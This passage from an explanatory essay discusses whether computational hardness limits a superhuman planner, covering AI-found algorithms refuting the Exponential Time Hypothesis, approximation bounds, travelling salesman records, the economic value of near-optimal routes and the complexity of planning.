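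AI models have now weakened some of these assumptions. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that three days earlier the US National Security Agency had urged operators of sensitive systems to switch to post-quantum methods sooner. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advising people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses elliptic curves or RSA, which depends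 on the difficulty of factoring.

The companies haven't published the attacks, so outsiders can't tell how much faster they are than older ones. If an attack is only a thousand times faster, users can respond with slightly longer keys. A polynomial-time attack would force them to abandon the affected systems. Either way, the discovery weakens the best example for the view that hardness limits a superhuman planner, because the difficulty of code-breaking turned out to depend partly on which algorithms people had found. It doesn't show that the real world is Algorithmica or Heuristica, because the post-quantum systems remain unbroken and, as long as they do, public-key cryptography exists.

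Kelley (2026), in *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, notes that Anthropic has published four papers with techniques for tackling lattice problems, though these don't show that any post-quantum system is weak. According to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. If other laboratories do the same, a lack of published attacks will become weaker evidence that the remaining ciphers are hard to break.

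## The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found algorithms that solve 3-SAT in subexponential time, meaning the exponent in the running time grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture theorists had relied on for 27 years, implied that no such algorithm exists.

### What the conjecture ruled out

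Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It says that for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. The best guarantee known at practical sizes is 1.307^n, which equals 2^(0.386n). Under ETH, better algorithms could lower the 0.386, but only to some limit above zero.

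The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) says that the advantage over exhaustive search on k-SAT, where clauses have up to k variables, disappears as k grows. More precisely, it says that for every ε greater than 0, there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1 − ε)n) steps. SETH implies ETH, so an algorithm that refutes ETH also refutes SETH.

Researchers used these conjectures to derive limits on how fast other problems could be solved. As Computational Complexity explains, ETH implied that finding k people who all know one another in a group of n takes time that grows as n to a power roughly proportional to k, so no method could do much better than trying every set of k people. SETH also implied limits for problems that already had polynomial algorithms. Backurs and Indyk proved in 2015 that if SETH is true, no algorithm can compute the minimum number of edits needed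 to turn one text of length n into another in much less than n^2 steps. The refutation removes this argument but doesn't supply a faster method.

### How the models refuted it

Anthropic's model found its algorithm on 16 October. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), it produced 14 million tokens, or fragments of text, and had no human input. OpenAI's paper is dated the following day. Both algorithms are deterministic, so they make no random guesses, and both count a formula's satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. Their running time is

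2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n))),

where the O hides a constant factor.

Both results come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound, with log log n squared, which still refutes ETH. Szeider checked that the Lean statement expresses the intended result.

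People then had to work out what the models had done. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to examine the refutation of their own conjecture with Ryan Williams. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs with weaker bounds. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simplification a month later.

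### Counting with a dial

OpenAI's paper contains two algorithms. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the one in the main text with an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose at least one of Ann and Bo must come to a meeting, and at least one of Bo and Cy. Five of the eight possible guest lists obey both rules: the four that include Bo, and the one with only Ann and Cy.

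The algorithm turns each rule into a score. The variables a, b and c are 1 if Ann, Bo and Cy come, respectively, and 0 if they don't. The first rule's score is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 1 if Ann or Bo comes and 0 if neither does. Multiplying the two rules' scores gives 1 for a valid list and 0 for any other, so adding up the products over all eight lists gives 5.

If the rules had no one in common, a program could count the valid lists for each rule separately and multiply the counts. Here they share Bo. The algorithm loosens this link with a number T that works like a dial. In the second rule only, it replaces b with

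(1 − T) × b + T × c.

At T = 0 nothing has changed. At T = 1 the second rule involves only Cy, so the problem splits into one part for Ann and Bo and another for Cy. Ann and Bo have three valid combinations and Cy has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3.

The true count is the total at T = 0. A program can calculate it from T = 1 because the total changes with T in a regular way. In this example the total is 5 − 2T, a straight line. A program designed for a straight line needs only the height and slope at T = 1. The height is 3 and the slope is −2, so the total at T = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5.

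In a large formula the line becomes a polynomial curve, which the algorithm reconstructs from several dial positions. It first rewrites the formula so that each variable appears in only a few clauses, which keeps the curve simple enough to reconstruct from a few readings. At each position it must also compute the slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on. This takes a lot of computation because any movement of the dial links the groups again.

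In a densely connected formula, no parameter setting removes every link between groups. The algorithm therefore lets the clauses in one group depend on a few summaries of the other groups, such as how many of a group's variables are true. It tries every combination of summary values and does a separate count for each group each time. Three summaries with 11 possible values each would give 1,331 combinations.

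The difficulty is keeping all these costs down at once. Smaller groups are quicker to count but need more summaries, and using fewer dial positions means working out more rates of change at each. OpenAI's model found a construction that balances the costs, but the number of groups grows only as

√(ln n) / (ln ln n)^2.

With the constant factor set to 1, this expression is about 0.46 when n is 2^64 and doesn't reach 2 until n is about 2^83,000. Splitting the variables doesn't help an algorithm unless it can divide them into at least two groups.

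### Merging a network of tables

Anthropic's algorithm reduces the formula to a network of tables, as Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. The network has K nodes, and every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. Each node has a table that gives a number for every combination of its strings. The task is to multiply the nodes' numbers for each setting of all the strings, then add up the products. Roughly, a node stands for a group of clauses, the shared bits stand for variables that two groups have in common, and the total is the number of satisfying assignments.

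With three nodes, this amounts to multiplying matrices. If each string has N possible values, trying every setting takes about N^3 steps. But a method known since 1969 multiplies two N × N matrices in about N^2.81 steps, so it can sum over every setting in fewer steps than there are settings. It does this by calculating combined products whose unwanted parts cancel when they are added and subtracted.

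Anthropic's algorithm uses cancellation on larger networks. It rewrites the requirement that nodes agree on their shared bits as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which is quick to calculate in its own order. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the merged network. Each extra level of recursion squares the number of nodes and multiplies the exponent per shared bit by 1/√2, or about 0.71. The table starts with ten nodes and an exponent of 1 per shared bit, which corresponds to exhaustive search.

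| Levels of recursion | Nodes | Exponent per shared bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 10^4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10^16 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 10^64 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 10^1,024 | 0.03 |

Every two levels halve the exponent and quadruple the logarithm of the number of nodes, K, so the exponent falls in proportion to 1/√(log K), which is where the square root in the running time comes from. Beating the best existing methods on every kind of 3-SAT formula requires the exponent per bit to fall to about one ten-thousandth. In this simplified example, that would take 27 levels, and K would have about 134 million digits.

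### Where the saving begins

The running-time formula alone shows how slowly the saving grows. The next table illustrates this with base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant set to 1, though the real constants are much larger.

| Variables, n | Exponent in the running time |
|---|---|
| 2^16 | n |
| 2^64 | 0.75n |
| 2^256 | 0.5n |
| 2^1,024 | 0.31n |
| 2^65,536 | 0.06n |

Even with this generous constant, the algorithm is no better than exhaustive search at 65,536 variables. It improves on the existing guarantee of 2^(0.386n) only at about 2^560 variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even a saving at 2^64 variables would be useless, because storing one bit per variable would take more than two billion gigabytes and the algorithm would still need about 2^(10^19) steps.

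The number of variables beyond which the bound beats exhaustive search rises steeply with the constant. Using natural logarithms, Dias and Lima calculate that this number is about 10^32 if the constant is 2, 10^126 if it is 3, and 10^3,517 if it is 10. They also work out the constants in OpenAI's proof of its best bound. For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees no saving over exhaustive search until the number of variables and clauses exceeds 2^(10^9).

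Szeider asked at what input size the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search, whatever its proof guarantees. The algorithm with OpenAI's best bound does so at 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, and the version with the dial does so at about 2^(10^10) variables. On any formula that fits in any computer's memory, both algorithms try every assignment.

Anthropic's algorithm is no more practical. Majdoddin writes that both companies' papers state that nobody is meant to run the algorithms. He also reports Szeider's finding that, with five clauses per variable, Anthropic's algorithm beats exhaustive search only above 2^275,616 clauses.

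Researchers tried to reduce these sizes. Within four days of OpenAI's announcement, Majdoddin, working with Claude models, had lowered one of the crossover points for Anthropic's algorithm from 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420, for formulas with as many clauses as variables. For general 3-SAT, the estimate fell from 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). But Majdoddin also proved that a broad class of similar algorithms can't beat the best existing methods on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, no matter how well they are tuned. A practical algorithm would need a different way of merging the tables.

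OpenAI's dial has a similar weakness. In the example, Bo's weight in the second rule is 1 − T, which starts at 1 and reaches zero only at T = 1. In general, each weight is a polynomial that starts at 1 and can be zero at only a few dial positions, so the program can cut each link at only a few positions. But it needs readings from enough positions to reconstruct the curve, and at some of those positions it can cut very few links. Dias and Lima prove that this version of the method therefore needs at least 2^(c√n) steps on most random 3-SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable, for some constant c. Even when the variables form a simple chain, it needs at least 2^(c × n^(1/3)) steps. With c set to 1, a chain of a million variables would take at least 2^100 steps, although a program that moved along the chain could finish in a few million. OpenAI's other methods avoid this limit.

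### What it means for a superhuman planner

The refutation weakens the argument that computational hardness limits a planner's advantage, because P ≠ NP alone doesn't imply that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Adams argued that hardness results cover every algorithm any mind could devise. That is true of theorems, but ETH was a conjecture about every algorithm, and it turned out to be false. Two AI models refuted it within days of each other, after human theorists had failed to do so since 1999. This is direct evidence that a better reasoner can find algorithms that experts believed impossible.

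The refutation of ETH isn't evidence that a superintelligent reasoner would plan better, because it doesn't make it easier to find any schedule or route short enough to write down. Clause learning, by contrast, made many industrial formulas solvable without improving the worst-case guarantee for 3-SAT. A planner's practical advantage depends on discoveries like clause learning, and the refutation is little evidence of how many of those remain.

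The theoretical gain also doesn't extend to every hard problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the refutation does give subexponential algorithms for problems such as vertex cover. An example of vertex cover is placing as few cameras as possible at the junctions of a building so that every corridor has a camera at one or both ends. If the chosen junctions must also form a connected network, no subexponential algorithm is known. The natural translation into SAT then uses about n log n variables for n junctions, and the extra factor of log n outweighs the saving from the faster SAT algorithm.

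Algorithms that count solutions can also be used to simulate quantum computers on ordinary ones, and much faster simulation would make it harder for quantum computers to show an advantage. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) concludes that the new algorithms probably have little effect on that advantage, partly because they are unlikely to be practical.

### Slightly weaker limits

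*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine et al., 2026) shows that many of the lower bounds that relied on ETH survive almost unchanged under an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Brunner and colleagues dispute a WIRED headline's claim that the breakthrough had made decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

SH says that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because they divide the exponent n by only about √(log n). Reaching n^0.99 would require dividing it by n^0.01, which eventually grows much faster.

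Reductions give bounds for other problems. Translating a formula with s variables and clauses into a flat network, where no two links cross, can take about s^2 points. An algorithm that found a round trip through every point of an n-point flat network in 2^(n^0.49) steps would therefore solve the original formula in about 2^(s^0.98) steps, which SH rules out. The table gives some of these bounds, and each power in its last column stands for any power below the corresponding one under ETH.

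| Problem | Under ETH, the exponent grows at least like | Under SH, it grows faster than |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables | n | n^0.99 |
| Colouring n linked points with three colours | n | n^0.99 |
| Shortest tour of n points on a flat map | n^(1/2) | n^0.49 |
| Shortest tour of n points in three dimensions | n^(2/3) | n^0.66 |

SH can't replace ETH as the basis for bounds that depended on a logarithmic factor. Suppose a manager has k posts to fill and k candidates for each, and everyone chosen must get along. Trying every team takes k^k steps. ETH implied that no method could do fundamentally better, but SH doesn't rule out one that takes 2^k steps. For 20 posts, such a method would cut the work from about 10^26 steps to about a million. Nobody has found one, and Szeider has proposed a separate conjecture that none exists.

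A version of SETH without a limit on clause length also remains open, because the new algorithms need a fixed maximum clause length. Under this version, no algorithm can solve every formula in 2^((1 − ε)n) steps for any ε > 0, ignoring a factor polynomial in the number of clauses.

### The case for P ≠ NP

NP-hardness results also still hold, because the reductions behind them are proven. P versus NP remains open, because a subexponential running time such as 2^(√n) still grows faster than any polynomial.

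The refutation weakens one reason for believing that P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists reasons Bill Gasarch gave two years earlier, including that many people had looked for a fast SAT algorithm without success. People had also long failed to refute ETH, so failure to find an algorithm is now weaker evidence that none exists. Gasarch was more persuaded by the fact that a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP. The new algorithms don't weaken that reason, because they don't bring any NP-hard problem close to polynomial time.

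Unconditional theorems about particular methods survive as well, such as Haken's lower bound for resolution on the pigeonhole formulas.

AI models have since added to these theorems. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson 2026) describes the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved on 23 November. It concerns the permanent. If a table shows which of n workers can do which of n jobs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different suitable job. Anthropic's model proved that any general formula-like procedure made only of additions and multiplications needs at least e^(c × (ln n)^(4/3)) operations to calculate the permanent, for some positive constant c. That eventually exceeds every polynomial, because n^d is only e^(d × ln n). The best known method takes about 2^n operations, far more than the proven minimum.

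## How much near-optimal answers are worth

Most of the hardness results so far apply to planners that require the exact optimum, and a delivery firm seldom does. If the firm can find a route within minutes that is 1 per cent longer than the shortest, NP-hardness makes its route only 1 per cent longer. But its competitors can get an equally good route from the same software, so a superintelligent planner could do only slightly better than they do. The value of that advantage depends on how close ordinary software gets to the optimum and how quickly rewards rise as the remaining gap closes.

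### Approximation ratios

Theorists grade an approximate method by its worst result. A method for finding short tours has an approximation ratio of 1.5 if its tour is never more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. In a maximisation problem, a ratio of 7/8 means the method always achieves at least 7/8 of the best possible score.

A program can get within almost any chosen percentage of the best answer to the suitcase problem, which theorists call knapsack. Suppose a shipper has 100 items, each light enough to go in a container alone, and the most valuable is worth $1,000. The program rounds every value down to a multiple of ten cents, then goes through the items one at a time, keeping a table of the lightest way to reach each total value. There are at most a million totals, so this takes about 100 million steps, or a tenth of a second at a billion steps a second. Rounding loses less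 than ten cents per item, or less than $10 in all. The best load is worth at least $1,000, so the program's load is within 1 per cent of the best.

In the knapsack problem, finding a load within a fraction ε of the best value takes about n^3/ε steps for n items, so each extra decimal place of accuracy takes ten times as long. With 100 items and a computer that does a billion steps per second, finding a load within a millionth of the best would take about 17 minutes, while trying all 2^100 loads would take 40 trillion years.

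The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is less forgiving. Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng (2026), in *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP*, note that if distances can be arbitrary numbers, no polynomial-time method guarantees any fixed ratio unless P = NP. Real distances usually obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third place is never a short cut. For these metric instances, Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a method in the 1970s that guarantees a ratio of 1.5:

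1. Join all the places with the shortest set of links that leaves none cut off. This is no longer than the best tour, because a tour with one link removed still joins everything.
2. Pair up the places that have an odd number of links, using the shortest extra links possible. These add at most half the length of the best tour. (Visiting only those places, in the best tour's order, gives a loop no longer than that tour. Taking every other link of the loop gives one pairing and the remaining links give another, so one of the two is at most half the loop.)
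3. Every place now has an even number of links, so a driver can travel each link once and return to the start. Skipping places already visited can only shorten the trip.

In the earlier example of a driver with a bank, a clinic and a market on one straight road, the first step gives 11 km of links. Only the clinic and the market have an odd number of links. Joining them adds 11 km, for a total of 22 km, which is the shortest tour.

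For more than 40 years, nobody improved on the guarantee of 1.5 times the shortest tour, and the eventual improvement was tiny. *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) gives the current guarantee as 1.5 minus about 10^−34. On a tour of 7.5 million km, the difference is less than a billionth of the width of a proton. *Approximating the Rural Postman Problem below 3/2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for routes that must cover certain streets.

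In the other direction, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) proved in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* that guaranteeing a ratio below 111/110 for metric TSP is NP-hard. They found the key construction with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs. The best possible guarantee could therefore be anywhere from about 1 per cent to nearly 50 per cent above the optimum.

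Problems with more structure allow better guarantees. For points on a flat map with straight-line distances, polynomial-time methods can get within any fixed percentage of the shortest route. Liu and colleagues, who worked with GPT-5.6, improved the guarantee for routes where the driver also spends time at each stop. If a courier spends ten minutes at every door and never more than two minutes driving between doors, their method guarantees a round within 10 per cent of the shortest. But visiting the doors in any order would give a round within 20 per cent of the shortest, because the time spent at the doors is the same in every order.

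Maximum clique, the problem of finding the largest group of people who all know one another, resists even crude approximation. Johan Håstad and later David Zuckerman proved that for any ε greater than 0, it is NP-hard to tell networks of n people that contain a group of n^(1−ε) from networks with no group larger than n^ε. With ε = 0.1 and a million people, those formulas give a group of about 250,000 and a group of three. (The theorem covers sufficiently large networks, so the numbers are only an illustration.)

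A method that guaranteed a clique at least half the size of the largest could be used to guarantee one nearly as large as the largest. To see why, form a new club whose members are ordered pairs of people from the old one. Two pairs know each other if the people in each position are either the same person or acquainted. If the largest clique in the old club has 10 people, the largest in the new club has 100 pairs, so the method would find a clique of at least 50 pairs. The people in the first positions all know one another, and so do the people in the second, so one of those groups must have at least eight members. In general, a guarantee of 50 per cent becomes one of about 71 per cent, and combining more people at a time pushes it as close to 100 as anyone likes. Theorists have proved that some guarantees close to 100 per cent are NP-hard to achieve, so guaranteeing half is NP-hard too.

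This result concerns worst-case networks. In large random networks, even the simple method that Karp challenged researchers to beat finds a group about half the size of the largest one.

### Why coin tosses are hard to beat

The goal in MAX-3-SAT is to find an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible, where each clause has three different variables. A program that sets every variable by tossing a coin satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average, because a clause fails only if all three of its parts are false, which happens one time in eight. A program can guarantee at least that fraction by setting one variable at a time to whichever value gives the higher expected number of satisfied clauses if the remaining variables were set by coin toss. On a formula with 800 clauses, this method always satisfies at least 700.

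Håstad proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed amount more than 7/8 unless P = NP. His proof starts from parity equations with three variables each. As Liu and colleagues state the result, for every δ greater than 0 it is NP-hard to distinguish two kinds of system:

- some assignment satisfies at least a share 1 − δ of the equations;
- no assignment satisfies more than a share 1/2 + δ.

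The limit for MAX-3-SAT follows from translating the equations into clauses. An equation such as "an odd number of Ann, Bo and Cy are coming" forbids four of the eight possible guest lists, so it can be written as four clauses that each forbid one list. A list that obeys the equation satisfies all four clauses, while any other list violates exactly one. In the first kind of system, some assignment therefore satisfies nearly every clause. In the second, about half the equations fail and each failure violates one of four clauses, so no assignment satisfies more than 7/8 + δ/4 of the clauses. Any method that guaranteed noticeably more than 7/8 could therefore distinguish the two kinds of system.

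Håstad proved separately that the limit holds even for formulas with an assignment that satisfies every clause. Yet clause-learning solvers find such assignments for many industrial formulas.

These limits assume only that P ≠ NP, so they still hold after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Some of the sharpest limits also used to depend on Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, which AI has now proved. In a unique game, every point in a network gets one of k colours, and each link specifies which colour at one end goes with each colour at the other. If every link can be satisfied, finding a colouring that does so is easy, because choosing one point's colour determines its neighbours' colours, then theirs, and so on. The conjecture says that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where nearly all, but not all, of the links can be satisfied from those where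 almost none can.

OpenAI published a proof on 6 October 2026, and *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) lists it among the results with a proof in Lean. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the result makes it NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming on many problems. Semidefinite programming is a more powerful relative of the linear relaxations used in integer programming.

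One of these problems is MAX-CUT, an example of which is dividing staff between two shifts to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. Semidefinite programming guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. Before the proof, according to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the best limit that didn't rely on the conjecture was 16/17, or 94.1 per cent. The proof lowered that limit to match the 87.8 per cent guarantee. With this result, AI models strengthened one part of the theory of hardness in the same month that they overturned another.

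| Problem | Best guarantee known in polynomial time | NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | any accuracy short of exact | the exact optimum |
| Metric TSP | just under 1.5 times the shortest tour | less than 1.009 times |
| MAX-3-SAT | 7/8 of the best | any fixed amount more |
| MAX-CUT | 87.8% of the best | any fixed amount more |
| Maximum clique | little better than picking one person | any fixed share of the best |

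### What ordinary software achieves

Practical methods for the TSP do far better than these guarantees. In *Experimental Analysis of Heuristics for the STSP*, David Johnson and Lyle McGeoch write that good heuristics typically get within 1 or 2 per cent of the shortest tour. They add that the methods that guarantee any chosen accuracy on flat maps would probably be too slow to compete.

On the 1,904,711-city world tour, more accurate answers take more computing time. According to *Solving the Large-Scale TSP Problem in 1 h*, software can get within 15 per cent of the optimum in 30 minutes and within 0.1 per cent in a few hours. After that, progress slows a lot. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* lists the record tours since 2003.

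| Period | Reduction in the record |
|---|---|
| June 2003 to November 2008 | 2,478 km |
| November 2008 to October 2011 | 169 km |
| October 2011 to February 2021 | 22 km |
| February 2021 to October 2025 | 44 metres |

The shortest known tour is 7,515,756 km long, at most 0.0471 per cent above the optimum. (*Complexity no Bar to AI* gives a gap of 0.0474 per cent for 2007, but that figure combines a 2007 lower bound with a 2011 tour.) Nobody has improved the lower bound since 2007, so the 3,538 km between the bound and the tour may be mostly due to a weak bound rather than a tour longer than the optimum.

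Searches for a short tour of 71,009 cities in China show roughly how much running time it takes to improve a near-optimal answer by a fraction of a per cent. University of Waterloo's *CH71009* records that in 2001 a local search program took four hours to find a tour 0.14 per cent above the lower bound. Keld Helsgaun's program LKH took about five days, on a different computer, to reach 0.029 per cent. That improvement of about a ninth of a percentage point took about thirty times as much running time.

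Proving that a tour is optimal can take much longer than finding it. Helsgaun found a tour of the 81,998 South Korean bars within an hour of receiving the data. Its length, given in the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, was 0.09 per cent above the optimum. A day later he had the optimal tour. Proving that it was optimal took about two more months, and the whole project used roughly 44 years of processor time. The proof did not shorten the tour, so a delivery firm would have gained only certainty from it.

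Rivals can also find tours this good. *Cascaded Large-Scale TSP Solving with Unified Neural Guidance* (2025) compares five programs on five instances with 10,150 to 13,584 cities. With an hour per run, every program averaged within 0.02 per cent of the optimum on every instance, so perfect planning would save at most 200 metres on average on a 1,000 km route.

Some problems are less well solved. For the network design problem dano3mip, the relaxation leaves room for an improvement of up to 13 per cent.

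### What the last per cent is worth

Suppose a firm's delivery fleet would cost $100 million a year to run with optimal routes, and each extra 1 per cent of distance adds $1 million. The firm and its only rival are bidding for an exclusive contract, which goes to the bidder with the lower costs. The rival's routes are 1 per cent longer than optimal. In the last column of the table, the firms' other costs also differ, by an unpredictable amount that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $2 million.

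| Gap from the optimum | Annual cost | Chance of winning if only routes differ | Chance if other costs also differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $105.0 million | 0% | 2% |
| 1% | $101.0 million | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | $100.1 million | 100% | 67% |
| 0% | $100.0 million | 100% | 69% |

Each improvement saves less in running costs as the gap to the optimum shrinks. Going from 5 to 1 per cent saves $4 million a year, going from 1 to 0.1 per cent saves $900,000, and reaching the optimum saves another $100,000. When firms compete for a contract and only their routes differ, going from 1 to 0.1 per cent is worth half the contract on average, while reaching the optimum adds nothing because the firm has already won.

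A planner's advantage in the contest depends on how much worse its rival's routes are. Against a rival whose routes were within 0.02 per cent of optimal, a perfect planner would still win every time if nothing else differed. With the other costs included, it would win only 50.4 per cent of the time. Good public software therefore removes most of the advantage, even in a winner-take-all contest, unless rivals still solve the planning problem badly.

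### Savings that companies have published

UPS's routing system, ORION, gives each of 55,000 American drivers a route every day. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, put the cost of building and introducing it at more than $295 million and expected the system to save $300 million to $400 million a year. Those savings come to about $5,500 to $7,300 per driver each year.

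These are UPS's own estimates of how much ORION improved on the company's earlier route planning. They measure the gain from having good software plan routes instead of experienced drivers, a gain that a superintelligent planner can't repeat at UPS. ORION also has to keep each driver's route reasonably consistent from day to day, so it doesn't aim for the shortest possible route.

Anbil, Gelman and colleagues (1991) similarly reported, in *Recent Advances in Crew-Pairing Optimization at American Airlines*, that better crew scheduling saved the airline more than $20 million a year, about 1.5 per cent of its crew costs of over $1.3 billion. The savings were large because both companies spend a lot, not because a slightly better plan brought a disproportionate reward.

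### When small improvements pay off

In these published cases, payoffs are usually proportional, meaning that 1 per cent less distance saves about 1 per cent of the mileage cost. But the sample is biased, because companies can measure fuel and wages and have little reason to publish how a better plan beat a competitor.

Thresholds are also common, because firms buy vans and hire drivers in whole numbers. If a depot with five vans needs 1 per cent less driving time, it usually still needs all five. But a company with 200 such depots needs about ten fewer vans out of 1,000, provided the depots' spare capacity varies evenly. Across many small decisions, thresholds therefore average out to a proportional saving. They matter most when a single threshold decides the outcome, as when supplies must reach a besieged town before its food runs out.

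Small improvements are worth the most in contests. Games and auctions are designed as contests, but a contest can also arise within a problem where a slightly worse answer costs only slightly more. In electricity markets, for example, the operator chooses which power stations will run so as to keep the total cost low. Johnson, Oren and Svoboda (1997), in *Equity and Efficiency of Unit Commitment in Competitive Electricity Markets*, found that schedules with almost the same total cost could bring individual stations very different profits. The last fraction of a per cent hardly matters to the operator, but it may determine whether a particular station runs at all.

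There is little evidence that solution quality decides contests outside games and auctions. Most commercial rivals also differ in price, service and reputation, and these differences make a small planning advantage matter less, just as the other costs did in the bidding example. A small advantage can still add up over repeated contests, as in a long chess match, unless the rival catches up. Improvements that compound, such as savings a firm reinvests, can also become large, although neither UPS nor American Airlines reported a gain of that kind.

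## Whether real planning resembles solver benchmarks

A delivery firm can use a solver to plan its routes because someone has already written down every stop, cost and constraint. AI researchers use "planning" more broadly to mean finding a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to one that meets a goal. In the simplest version, classical planning, the planner knows exactly what each action requires and what it changes. For example, driving a truck from Paris to London requires the truck to be in Paris and leaves it in London.

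Even this version differs from the problems on which most solver records were set, because a plan can be much longer than the description of the task. A tour of 30 cities has 30 legs. In the Chinese rings puzzle, the player removes rings from a bar, and the positions of some rings determine whether another can be moved. Removing 30 rings takes at least 715,827,882 moves.

### How hard planning is in theory

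In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a classical plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP, so planning is at least as hard as SAT and probably harder. The result holds even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

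A program can use so little memory because it never has to write the plan down. To find out whether a billion steps can lead from A to B, it tries every possible halfway point M, checking whether half a billion steps can lead from A to M and another half a billion from M to B. It splits each half in the same way. After 30 splits only single steps remain, so the program stores about 30 halfway points at a time, though it may run for an astronomical time.

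When actions have uncertain effects, the difficulty of planning depends on what the planner can see. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, shows that a planner that always sees the current situation can work out the best policy in time polynomial in the number of possible situations. That number can be enormous, since 50 yes-or-no facts produce about 10^15 situations. If part of the situation is hidden and the number of steps is limited, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The paper also shows that even unlimited preparation probably wouldn't let the planner choose the best actions quickly when the time came.

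Planning is harder for teams whose members see different things. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning for two or more such agents is NEXP-complete. Their proof resembles a test for two floor tilers. An examiner separately gives each tiler the location of one square on a huge floor, and each must say which tile goes there without conferring. They pass if their tiles match wherever the squares coincide or touch. To be sure of passing, they need a consistent design in advance for the whole floor, which can have about 10^24 squares even if each coordinate is only 40 binary digits long.

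| What the planner faces | Class | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Certain effects, situation described by a list of facts | PSPACE-complete | little memory is enough, but every known method can take exponential time |
| Chance effects, every situation listed and visible | P-complete | polynomial, but hard to speed up with many processors |
| Chance effects, hidden information, limited steps | PSPACE-complete | as in the first row |
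| Several agents with separate information, limited steps | NEXP-complete | provably no polynomial method |
| Hidden information, unlimited steps | undecidable in some versions | no program can answer every case |

The last row covers teams as well as single agents, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains. The NEXP result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, because theorists have proved that NEXP contains problems outside P.

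More information can also make it harder to plan optimally. Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, study a planner that sees in advance where its next few actions would lead, much as a navigation app shows a driver the traffic ahead. Making the best use of one step of look-ahead takes polynomial time, but with two or more steps it is NP-hard. The extra information can't hurt a planner that is free to ignore it, but getting the full benefit may take too much computation.

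All these results concern worst cases. Bylander concluded from them that people, like any intelligent creature, must plan by relying on easier cases or on approximation, because they don't have time for intractable computations. Easier cases exist even for teams. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) studied team problems in which, for example, one agent's actions don't affect another's situation, and found useful classes that can be solved optimally in polynomial time.

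### Some plan and the best plan

*New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (Helmert, 2006) classifies the domains, or kinds of task, from two planning competitions by difficulty.

| Finding some plan | Finding the shortest plan | Examples |
|---|---|---|
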